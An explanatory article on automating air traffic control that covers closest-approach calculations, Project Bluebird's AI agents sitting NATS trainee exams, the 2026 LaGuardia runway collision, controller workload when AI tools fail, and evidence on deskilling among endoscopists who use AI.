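To prevent a conflict, a controller has to know where every aircraft is, predict where each will be, spot the pairs that will come too close, and choose an instruction that keeps them apart. SMART plans traffic hours ahead and leaves all four tasks to controllers and their existing tools. Computers are good at predicting paths and comparing pairs when their sensors supply accurate positions, but choosing a safe instruction has proved much harder to automate.

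### Four tasks

Controllers rely mostly on equipment to know where each aircraft is. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking software that combines several kinds of radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast. The software updates each aircraft's position about every 6 seconds. An airliner flying at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour) covers 0.8 nautical miles in that time, so the tracked positions are never far out of date.

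A person or program predicts where an aircraft will be by projecting its path forward, allowing for wind, turns, climbs and the instructions it has already received. Spotting conflicts then means comparing pairs of aircraft. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Controllers rule out most pairs at a glance, for example when the two aircraft are at different levels and will stay there. A computer can check every pair each time the radar updates.

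Controllers choose each instruction from a large number of options. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, and that there are about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That makes 72 × 20 = 1,440 combinations of heading and level for one aircraft and about 2 million for a pair, before considering speed or timing. A turn that resolves one conflict may create another with a third aircraft. Computers can search millions of options, but they also need a way to tell which ones will stay safe if the aircraft don't fly exactly as predicted.

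### The closest approach of two aircraft

Suppose that two aircraft, A and B, fly straight and at constant speed at the same level. Let **r** be B's position relative to A, and let **v** be B's velocity minus A's. After a time t, B's position relative to A is **r** + **v**t, and the distance between them is the length of that arrow, |**r** + **v**t|. The square of the distance is

**r**·**r** + 2t(**r**·**v**) + t²(**v**·**v**).

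The dot means: multiply the two eastward parts, multiply the two northward parts, and add the results. The expression is smallest when

t = −(**r**·**v**) ÷ (**v**·**v**).

Putting this t back into |**r** + **v**t| gives the closest distance. If t comes out negative, the aircraft are already moving apart.

For example, A flies east at 480 knots. B starts 40 nautical miles east and 30 south of A and flies north at 420 knots. With east and north as positive:

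- **r** = (40, −30) and **v** = (−480, 420)
- **r**·**v** = 40 × (−480) + (−30) × 420 = −31,800
- **v**·**v** = 480² + 420² = 406,800
- t = 31,800 ÷ 406,800 = 0.078 hours, or 4.7 minutes
- **r** + **v**t = (2.5, 2.8), which is 3.8 miles long

The aircraft would pass 3.8 miles apart, inside the 5-mile minimum. A rough mental check could easily miss this because when B reaches the point where the paths cross, after 4 minutes 17 seconds, A is still 5.7 miles short of it, which is more than the minimum. The gap keeps shrinking for another 24 seconds because A is approaching the crossing point faster than B is leaving it.

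### How small errors cause false and missed alerts

The closest distance is sensitive to speed. This table changes only B's speed.

| B's speed | Time to closest approach | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 360 knots | 5.0 minutes | 0 miles (collision) |
| 390 knots | 4.8 minutes | 1.9 miles |
| 420 knots | 4.7 minutes | 3.8 miles |
| 450 knots | 4.5 minutes | 5.5 miles |
| 480 knots | 4.4 minutes | 7.1 miles |

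If a tool uses a speed of 420 knots for aircraft B, which actually flies at 450, it raises a false alert. If the two speeds are swapped, it misses a real conflict. In both cases, the tool calculates correctly from a speed that is wrong by only about 7 per cent.

Wind causes errors too, although some cancel out. If both aircraft hold a fixed heading in the same wind, the wind moves them equally, so **v** and the closest distance stay the same. But airliners on GPS routes steer to follow a fixed line over the ground. Suppose the forecast missed a 30-knot wind from the south. B has the wind behind it and speeds up to 450 knots over the ground, while A has it from the side and loses only about 1 knot. The two now pass 5.5 miles apart. Radar measures speed over the ground in the present wind, so a tool that uses radar makes errors mainly when conditions change ahead, such as a different wind after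 a turn or at a higher level.

Climbs and descents are harder still to predict. Pepper and colleagues compared predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s with a week of real British traffic. A standard aircraft performance model maintained by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, was wrong about descent rate by an average of 1,009 feet per minute. A model trained on past flights in the same airspace reduced the average error to 566 feet per minute. If an error of that size lasted two minutes, the predicted height would be wrong by more than the 1,000-foot minimum. The trained model also reduced the average error in airspeed from 23 knots to 17. In the example above, changing B's ground speed by about 22 knots is enough to move the pair from one side of the 5-mile minimum to the other.

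A designer can allow for such errors by flagging every pair that the tool expects to pass within 7 miles, but this lowers the alarm threshold and so adds false alarms. The tool can instead wait until the aircraft are closer to each other, when its prediction is more accurate. A 30-knot error puts an aircraft 5 miles out of place after ten minutes but only 1 mile after two. However, waiting leaves the controller less time to act on the prediction.

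British controllers work around these limits by not fully trusting their tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, watched controllers at work in two operations rooms and interviewed them. The conflict detection tools there base their predictions on the clearances controllers have issued. Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases need another look, and they compare one tool with another when in doubt. Their training also teaches them never to base a decision on tools alone.

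### Two AI agents take the trainees' exam

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tried to automate the choice of which instructions to give aircraft. Its researchers build AI agents that control simulated aircraft, and have tested two on the exercises that NATS sets its trainees.

New trainees at NATS spend five months on a basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt the exercises in Bluebird's simulator. Agents could practise on the training exercises without limit, but the researchers held back the exam exercises, as the college does with trainees. Each agent then controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam runs. An instructor watched each run, graded it on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and gave written reasons.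 A separate assessor considered all the reports together and judged each area satisfactory (a pass) or unsatisfactory (a fail). There is no fixed pass mark. A candidate rarely fails for a small isolated error but may fail for a repeated flaw in technique.

The agents sent their instructions through software, so the test left out radio communication. It also left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. The remaining four areas were safety, controlling, planning and coordination.

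One agent, Hawk, follows rules that the researchers drew from expert interviews and training materials. The other, Falcon, uses an optimisation program that repeatedly varies its planned flight paths and keeps the better versions. It looks for paths that are safe and efficient and that end at the agreed exit point and level.

To check whether examiners agreed on exam grades, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and others by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W, a measure of agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Both measures equal 1 when all the examiners rank the runs identically. The instructors agreed far more than chance would predict, and were as consistent about agents as about people. However, luck could still affect a borderline grade, especially with only three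 runs per agent.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The written reports helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, three of its aircraft failed to reach the level agreed with the next sector, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. The developers changed Hawk's rules to give exit levels more priority, and in August every aircraft reached its level. They also had Hawk look for conflicts and position aircraft earlier, which the assessor noted in the planning grade.

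Hawk improved quickly, in seven months, but its developers were working from the examiners' criticisms, so some of the gain may be specific to this exam. The exam is also only the first simulator exam in a controller's training, and a human trainee who passes it still has much more to learn. Medway has no thunderstorms like those that close half of a real sector.

### Predicting separation and ensuring it

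Both agents failed the assessment on safety, although neither let two aircraft lose separation. The assessor counted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. To ensure separation, an agent must give instructions that keep aircraft far enough apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or the radio fails, not just predict that they will stay apart if everything goes as expected.

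The crossing aircraft A and B show the difference. Suppose an agent turns A 5 degrees right to pass behind B. The formula now gives a closest distance of 6.2 miles, so the aircraft are predicted to stay separated. But if B flies at 390 knots instead of 420, the distance is only 4.5 miles. A 10-degree turn allows for that error, giving 8.6 miles, or 7.1 if B is 30 knots slow. The agent could also put A 1,000 feet below B. Once both are level, they stay separated at any speed, even if the controller can't reach either pilot.

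It is reasonable to fail an agent that never lost separation, because 90 minutes is a very short test. Suppose that each of Hawk's six failures had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a loss of separation. There would still be a 94 per cent chance that all six ended safely. If Hawk controlled a sector around the clock and made such errors at the same rate, it would lose separation about once a day. Examiners who assess technique as well as outcome can find this weakness without waiting for an accident.

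Nobody can ensure separation against every possible event. Two aircraft at different levels are no longer safe if one pilot climbs without permission. An experienced instructor can judge which deviations from the plan a good controller should allow for, but the developer of an AI agent has to list them explicitly. Each addition to the list also uses more fuel and airspace, because aircraft are given wider turns and lower levels.

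### Simulating an instruction before giving it

Kent and colleagues designed another Bluebird agent, Mallard, around such a list. Before it issues an instruction, Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic several times, with different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes of lost radio contact. If any pair of aircraft loses separation in any of these simulations, Mallard tries another standard manoeuvre and simulates the whole sector again, in case the change has caused a new conflict. It repeats the cycle every few seconds.

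To keep the search manageable, Mallard works only in airspace with fixed GPS routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, so aircraft in the two outer lanes stay at least 7 miles apart whatever their speeds. This layout ensures part of the separation before the agent acts. The design addresses the fault that examiners found in Hawk, but the evidence for it is thin so far, consisting of discussions with British controllers and tests on simplified traffic. A simulation also can't protect aircraft against events that its designers left out.

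Bluebird has also developed agents that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. This can take many thousands of hours of simulated control. The project's simulator runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so 10,000 hours of practice would take a little over eight days. The simulator also varies the aircraft's performance, because an agent that trains on identical flights may learn their exact paths and do badly with real ones.

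Kent and colleagues are cautious about learned agents because people find it hard to check why such an agent chose an instruction, and because some agents order constant small heading changes that would overwhelm a pilot on the radio. Another Bluebird team has reduced the second problem by combining the small changes into single instructions. Bluebird had developed five agents by January 2026, but its published exam grades cover only Hawk and Falcon, neither of which is this kind of agent, so it is too early to say whether a learned agent would be better at ensuring separation.

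*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely language models reproduce what human controllers say to pilots. It compares the wording and also uses a second language model to grade each answer on seven operational points, after checking that model's grades against those of experts. Similar wording is weak evidence of spatial reasoning, because "descend to 8,000 feet" and "descend to 9,000 feet" differ by only one digit, but 1,000 feet can be the entire vertical separation between two aircraft. The grades on operational points are better evidence if the grading model can work out where the aircraft will go.

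### Working controllers watch Hawk and Falcon

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether a better display would help controllers judge the agents Hawk and Falcon. Working controllers commented aloud as they watched the agents manage a simulated sector. For each aircraft, the screen marked the other traffic that the agent treated as relevant. It also showed Falcon's planned paths. Hawk has no plan to show because it decides only the next instruction.

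The marks helped controllers find mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft ahead as a risk because the one behind was catching up at 12 knots. The controllers called this "basically nothing". At that rate, a 10-mile gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5 miles. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would already have returned to its own route.

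Controllers found Hawk too cautious in some situations, while examiners had found it not careful enough in others, so its developers can't fix both problems by changing one safety margin. Hawk needs to distinguish a harmless catch-up from a crossing that leaves no room for error, which is much of what trainees learn to do.

Falcon's complete plans gave controllers more information but were harder to follow. An agent that plans for every aircraft at once may turn one aircraft for a good reason that involves three others, and a controller has to trace all of them to find that reason. Controllers also lost trust in an agent when they saw it repeat a mistake. They often judged the agents to be below professional standards, and a clearer display didn't change that. These findings are preliminary and come from people thinking aloud, so they can't show how often a busy controller would catch a bad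 instruction.

According to Procter and Rouncefield, a Bluebird agent in service could either control the sector while a controller supervises it, or recommend instructions while a controller runs the sector. JARVIS, a European research project, is developing digital assistants for pilots, control towers and airports. Any assistant should be judged on how well it and the controller work together, which an agent's solo exam does not measure. Carvell and colleagues consider Eurocontrol's ARGOS prototype the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions. It relies on hand-written rules of thumb.

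The next step for Bluebird is a live shadow trial, in which an agent would receive data on real traffic and decide what to do while controllers ran the sector as usual. None of the agent's instructions would reach a pilot. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) wrote in January, in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, that Bluebird aimed to carry out the world's first such trial of a sector, but that the live data link was still in development. Aerospace America reported that the partners planned the trial for 2026. The project's two papers from November describe no live trial, and Procter and Rouncefield write that the details of any deployment remain unspecified. So far, NATS has put the simulator to practical use with people. It helped to assess applicants for trainee posts in autumn 2025, according to NATS (2026).

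A shadow trial would expose an agent to real winds, real pilots and imperfect data without risk to passengers. However, it can't fully show how the agent's plans would turn out. Once the human controller turns an aircraft that the agent would have left alone, the traffic no longer matches the agent's plan. Examiners could compare individual decisions, but they would still need a simulator to see the result of an hour of the agent's own instructions.

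### The collision at LaGuardia

On the night of 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital, six with serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), published in April, does not give a cause. The collision shows what can happen when a warning system lacks reliable data on one of the vehicles it has to track, although no AI agent was involved.

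The jet was Air Canada Express flight 8646 from Montreal, with 76 people on board. Two controllers were in the tower, the normal number for that shift. One controlled the runway (the local position). The other directed aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways (the ground position) and was also in charge of the tower. Traffic was heavier than planned because delays had more than doubled the number of flights scheduled after 10 p.m., according to WTOP News' *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026).

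Elsewhere at the airport, a United Airlines jet had twice abandoned its take-off, and its crew then declared an emergency because an odour was making flight attendants ill. The ground controller was coordinating the response, so the local controller worked combined positions, taking over the ground radio frequency as well. The local controller had done the job for about 18 years and had started the shift less than an hour earlier, according to CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision*.

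Seven emergency vehicles set out towards the United jet, led by a fire truck with the call sign Truck 1. They had to cross runway 4, where flight 8646 was about to land. The times below come mainly from CNN and from AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. Times marked "about" are calculated from intervals in the published accounts.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:35:07 | The local controller clears the jet to land on runway 4 |
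| 11:35:28 | The emergency vehicles leave their station |
| About 11:35:47 | Another radio call blocks a transmission from Truck 1 |
| About 11:36:59 | Truck 1 asks to cross runway 4 |
| 11:37:04 | The same controller clears Truck 1 and the vehicles behind it to cross. The jet is 130 feet above the ground, about a quarter of a mile from the runway |
| 11:37:11 | The jet passes over the end of the runway |
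| 11:37:12 | The controller calls "stop" |
| 11:37:20 | The controller again tells Truck 1 to stop |
| About 11:37:22 | The jet's nose wheel touches down |
| About 11:37:24 | The jet hits the truck at about 90 knots (104 mph) |

Only about 20 seconds passed between the clearance to cross and the collision. The controller took 8 seconds to notice the mistake and call "stop", and the truck's crew lost most of the remaining 12. One firefighter heard the first call but didn't realise it was for them until the controller named the truck. By then they were entering the runway, and the truck had been speeding up the whole time. It turned left just before the impact, and the jet's rudder also moved left, too late to help.

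### Why the warning system stayed silent

LaGuardia has a system designed to prevent this kind of accident, but it gave no warning that night. The system, ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X), tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground, predicts their paths, and gives controllers a visual and spoken warning if two of them are likely to collide.

ASDE-X combines ordinary radar, which picks up reflections from any large object, with signals from transponders, radio units that identify an aircraft or vehicle and help locate it. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, so the system had to track them by radar alone. The radar had trouble telling them apart because they were close together, and their marks on the display kept merging and separating. Investigators wrote that the system could not "reliably determine their positions, or tracks", according to The Spokesman-Review's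 *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. It therefore couldn't relate the truck's path to the jet's and predicted no conflict.

For the closest-approach calculation, the system had good data for the jet but no dependable **r** or **v** for the truck. Merging marks can corrupt both. If two parked vehicles 100 feet apart appear as one mark and then as two a second later, software that confuses them will calculate that a parked truck has moved 100 feet in a second, or about 60 knots. Designers have to make a tracker ignore such jumps to prevent constant false alarms, but a tracker that discards doubtful data may also discard data from a truck that is really moving.

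The FAA had already advised airports with ASDE-X in May 2025 to fit transmitters to their emergency vehicles, but had not required it, according to FOD News. The system operates at 35 major American airports. On the day the preliminary report came out, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs LaGuardia, said it had not yet made any equipment changes.

Another automatic system, the red lights set into the taxiway, did work. These lights warn drivers not to enter a runway when an aircraft is using it. They came on as the jet approached and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, when Truck 1 had reached the edge of the runway. They are designed to go out two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing. The system only has to detect an approaching aircraft, and the jet was easy to track. ASDE-X had to predict that a particular truck would meet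 the jet, which was harder. The lights didn't stop the truck, perhaps because the driver had just received permission to cross. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, told the Associated Press that they may also have been hard to see on wet pavement in the dark.

It isn't certain that a warning in the tower would have prevented the collision. AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators needed to do more work to find out. ASDE-X could have predicted the conflict only once the truck began to move, so it could have saved at most a few of the 8 seconds the controller took to notice. Those seconds might have been enough, since the convoy had been waiting about 300 feet short of the line where vehicles must stop for the runway. But the crew would still have had to understand that the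 controller's call was for them.

A tool that checked instructions could have warned the controller sooner. At 11:37:04 the controller cleared vehicles onto a runway where a jet, cleared to land two minutes earlier, was seven seconds from the runway's end. A program with access to both clearances and the jet's position could have flagged the conflict before the truck moved, without tracking the truck. Speech recognition could supply the clearances, but only if it transcribed them correctly. False alarms would also be a problem, because controllers routinely let vehicles cross while an arriving aircraft is still several miles away. Nobody has shown that such a tool would have worked that night, but it would have failed for different reasons from ASDE-X, which makes it a better second check than another program using the same radar.

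### Reasoning from incomplete data

A machine that controls or monitors traffic can reason only from the data its sensors and other inputs supply. Because of the missing transponders at LaGuardia, even a more advanced AI system could not have calculated a reliable path for Truck 1 from the merging radar marks, though it might have inferred that a convoy was heading for the runway. A conflict detection tool for aircraft in flight has a similar weakness if it relies on the controller's clearances. If a pilot mishears "8,000" as "6,000" and nobody catches the error, the tool may keep predicting that the aircraft will level off at 8,000 feet until the radar shows otherwise.

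People also have gaps in their information, but they can draw on sources that the machine doesn't have. The controller at LaGuardia had spoken to the crews of both the jet and the truck. A controller may also look out of the tower window or ask a driver where he is. These sources help only if the controller has time to use them and knows that the machine's information is incomplete. The absence of an alarm doesn't show this, but a display could, for instance by shading an area where the system has lost reliable tracks. The shading would have to be rare enough that controllers don't learn to ignore it.

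This also limits what exams for AI agents can show. In Bluebird's simulator, an agent sees only a wind forecast, so it has to cope with some uncertainty. But Pepper and colleagues write that researchers must still set up rare events by hand, such as radio failures and aircraft entering airspace without permission. An agent could pass all four parts of the trainees' exam without meeting an aircraft that is missing from its data. Examiners could add an exercise in which an aircraft disappears from the agent's data while still flying in the simulation, to test whether the agent keeps other aircraft clear of where it should be.

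## Workload when the AI works and when it fails

If an AI tool saves controllers time, their employer can let them do less work or give them more traffic. The extra traffic may be manageable while the tool works but not when it fails. To judge this, the employer has to know how much work a controller has both when the tool works and when it fails.

### Four measures of workload

The simplest measure of workload is the share of time a person is busy. An observer adds up the minutes a controller spends talking, typing and looking for conflicts, and divides by the length of the shift. This helps with planning because it shows roughly how much more traffic the controller could handle. But it counts a minute of routine calls the same as a minute spent working out what to do with a disabled aircraft, and the observer can't see when someone is thinking.

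Researchers can measure an operator's spare capacity by adding a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A slower response means the main task is leaving less attention to spare. This works in a simulator, but in a real control room the light would be a dangerous distraction.

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers combine the six ratings into a score out of 100. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares 19 articles that used a standard set of simulated flying tasks. Scores averaged 25 for easy versions (range 10 to 56) and 63 for hard ones (range 45 to 77), so a score of 50 could come from either. The questionnaire is better for comparing two designs with the same people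 than for setting one workload limit for everyone.

Physiological measures include heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity, which electrodes on the scalp record as an electroencephalogram (EEG). They run continuously and don't interrupt the work, but they can be ambiguous. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* reports a video game experiment in which players' pupils widened most at moderate difficulty, so a smaller pupil could mean that the game was too easy or too hard. In EEG recordings, *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that slow theta waves strengthen as a task gets harder, but they also strengthen as people become less vigilant, according to *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019). Alpha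 waves help to distinguish a harder task from lower vigilance, since they weaken with difficulty and strengthen with drowsiness.

These measures often give different results. Correlations between NASA-TLX scores and heart-rate variability (differences in the time between heartbeats) are typically only 0.10 to 0.30, according to *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding*. Even at 0.30, one measure accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the other. One reason is that people rate the whole task afterwards on the questionnaire, while the heart responds within seconds or minutes. People also differ in how they rate effort and in how their bodies react to it.

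Disagreement between measures can be informative. Suppose a controller with a new tool makes no more errors and is busy for the same 48 minutes an hour, but reports much more effort. The controller may be compensating for a poor design and have little capacity left for an emergency. An employer who counted only errors and minutes would miss this.

### Too much work and too little

Overloaded people tend to concentrate on one problem and lose track of the others. Conklin and colleagues describe how attention can narrow so much that a person misses a real alert elsewhere on the display. This narrowing has no outward signs, so a colleague may not know to help.

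Too little work does harm more slowly. Di Flumeri and colleagues had 14 professional Italian controllers supervise simulated traffic around an airport. Software planned the arrivals and sent instructions to the aircraft automatically, and the controllers were to intervene only in the very rare conflicts or emergencies. Their vigilance fell during the long automated session, as indicated by brain recordings, eye tracking, performance and their own reports.

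Psychologists often draw the relation between demand and performance as an upside-down U, with performance best at moderate demand. Grzeszczuk and colleagues apply one version, the Yerkes–Dodson law, to air traffic control. The curve is a reasonable warning against both extremes, but it doesn't show what workload is best for a particular job. It is also hard to refute, because researchers can explain almost any poor result afterwards by saying that demand was too low or too high.

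### A merged sector and a failed tool

Suppose a controller handles 40 aircraft an hour and spends 72 seconds on each. The controller is then busy for 2,880 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour, or 80 per cent of the time. An AI tool cuts the time per aircraft to 54 seconds, which reduces the load to 60 per cent. The employer then merges sectors until the controller has 53 aircraft an hour, which brings the load back to 80 per cent.

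| Situation | Aircraft an hour | Seconds each | Time busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 40 | 72 | 80% |
| With the AI | 40 | 54 | 60% |
| With the AI and merged sectors | 53 | 54 | 80% |
| AI fails, sectors not merged | 40 | 72 | 80% |
| AI fails, sectors merged | 53 | 72 | 106% |

If the tool fails after the merger, the controller has 3,816 seconds of work each hour and falls behind by 216 seconds an hour, the equivalent of three aircraft. Without the merger, the same failure would only return the controller to the old workload.

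When an employer turns all the time saved into extra traffic,

load after failure = planned load ÷ (1 − share of time saved).

Here the planned load is 80 per cent and the tool saves a quarter of the time, so the load when the tool fails is 80 ÷ 0.75, or about 107 per cent (106 with traffic rounded down to 53). At that planned load, any tool that saves more than 20 per cent of the time will leave the controller overloaded when it fails. The more time the tool saves, the greater the overload. If it halved the time per aircraft and the employer doubled the traffic, a failure would push the load to 160 per cent.

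The employer could instead base the limit on what the controller can handle without the AI. At 45 aircraft an hour, the controller would be busy 68 per cent of the time with the AI and 90 per cent without it. The employer would then gain five aircraft an hour from the AI, not 13.

### What the sum leaves out

Aircraft don't arrive at even intervals. If 20 of the 53 arrive within 15 minutes, they create 1,080 seconds of work in 900 seconds, a load of 120 per cent with the AI working perfectly. If the AI fails at the start of those 15 minutes, the load is 160 per cent, and the controller is nine minutes behind by the end.

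The 54 seconds may also not include checking the AI's output. If checking takes 6 seconds per aircraft, the controller in the merged sector is busy 88 per cent of the time even while the AI is working. After a failure, a controller who is out of practice and has lost track of the traffic may need longer than the old 72 seconds. At 90 seconds per aircraft, the load would be 133 per cent.

Merging sectors can also change how much work each aircraft takes. If each aircraft stays for 15 minutes, the controller has about 13 on the screen at once, up from 10. The number of pairs that could conflict rises from 45 to 78, so each aircraft may take longer to handle. But controllers no longer have to coordinate flights across the old boundary.

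The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. It ignores that controllers can look at one aircraft while listening to another, and that they can drop low-priority requests. It also ignores that planners can reduce the traffic entering the sector, though not the traffic already there. The exact figure of 106 per cent is therefore unreliable.

A backlog is also more dangerous in air traffic control than in an office, because an aircraft flying at 480 knots travels 24 nautical miles while it waits three minutes for an instruction.

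### *Ironies of Automation*

The best-known argument about what automation leaves for people to do comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. It is mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works, with some examples from cockpits. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
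2. People can't watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens.
3. They can't check decisions that a computer makes faster and from more information than they could.
4. Someone who only watches has no detailed picture of the process, and building one takes time.
5. Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
6. Taking over demands more skill than normal work, because something has usually gone wrong.

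Bainbridge concludes that automation gives people a task that only someone already in control could do. Ironically, the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

The first premise holds for the simulator in the Italian experiment, where software ran the arrivals, but not for a conflict detection tool, because the controller still decides on and gives every instruction. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that act, and a designer can avoid much of the problem by automating earlier stages, such as detecting conflicts.

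Bainbridge overstated the limit on how long people can watch effectively. Relying on Mackworth's experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot do it for more than about half an hour. The English mammogram readers worked for two hours with no fall in detection. But they made a judgement every minute or so, and a supervisor of automated traffic has much less to do.

The premise about checking is partly right. A controller can't confirm that a computer has found the best of two million options, but can often see that its choice is safe, for instance because one aircraft will pass well behind the other. Bainbridge acknowledges that people can judge whether a decision is "acceptable". The difficulty comes when a person disagrees with a computer that the employer installed because human judgement wasn't good enough.

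Whether taking over is harder than normal work depends on why the AI failed. After a software crash on a calm afternoon, the controller only has to handle ordinary traffic. But if the AI failed because a storm produced traffic unlike any in its training data, that traffic is hard for people to manage too. If sectors have been merged, even ordinary traffic is too much for the controller.

The other two premises, about the picture and about skill, need more evidence. Even if all six are true, the conclusion follows only if the designer does nothing about the problems they describe. Bainbridge suggests remedies such as making automatic systems fail obviously, adding alarms that monitor other alarms, and shutting the process down automatically where that is cheap and simple. Air traffic control can't use the last remedy because aircraft have to keep flying.

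### Taking over

A person taking over from a machine has to notice that it has failed, understand the situation and act. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely, partly because they cover different steps.

A 2019 meta-analysis led by Bo Zhang, covering 129 studies, found that drivers of partly automated cars took about 3 seconds on average to take back control. Bainbridge reports that operators in manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The drivers' figure mostly measures how soon they steered or braked, while the operators wanted to understand the plant well enough to plan ahead. A controller with 13 aircraft needs an understanding closer to the operators', but may have only a few seconds to get it.

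A 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris also showed the gap between acting and understanding. People made route decisions with different degrees of computer help, and then the computer failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without it. They had perceived the basic facts about as well, but understood less of what the facts meant. A display that shows a controller all the aircraft may therefore not be enough to restore the controller's understanding of the traffic.

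These times also assume that the person knows about the failure, but some failures trigger no warning. In the driving simulator used for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automated car fails to detect a motorcyclist while overtaking and steers across the rider's path without alerting the driver, who can notice the danger only by watching the road. Likewise, a controller whose AI has overlooked one aircraft gets no request to take over, and everything else on the screen looks normal.

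A designer can give the controller more time to take over by limiting what the AI does before it fails. If an AI agent left every aircraft on a path that stays safe without further instructions, as NATS trainees learn to do, the controller would have several minutes to understand the traffic before having to make a decision. If the agent relied on small corrections every few seconds, the first conflict might come almost at once. The Bluebird examiners insist on ensuring separation, not just predicting it, and this would also make takeovers safer.

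### The Polish endoscopists

The most widely discussed recent evidence that people lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

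Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

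AI may not be the cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The doctors may also have worked faster, and they find less if they withdraw the camera too quickly. The study has no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou (2025) considers an important omission in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

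Two other results suggest caution. In the second period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, still lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier. A change in patients or pace would explain why both rates were low. Loss of skill could also explain it, if the doctors had come to search less carefully even with the software on. However, the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

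The speed of the fall is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss one rival explanation, a general drift in the doctors' skill, arguing that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. But the same argument counts against the idea that AI eroded their skills, especially since they still did nearly half of their examinations without it. A change of habit seems more likely. In an experiment that the study cites, people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker may also search less when they work without AI.

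### Evidence from Norway and elsewhere

If AI changes habits more than skills, the effect should fade once people stop using it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested 13 Norwegian doctors before, while and after they used AI. The table covers 5,013 examinations and shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

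| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the trial is too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors would probably have improved over the study's many months anyway, which could hide some harm.

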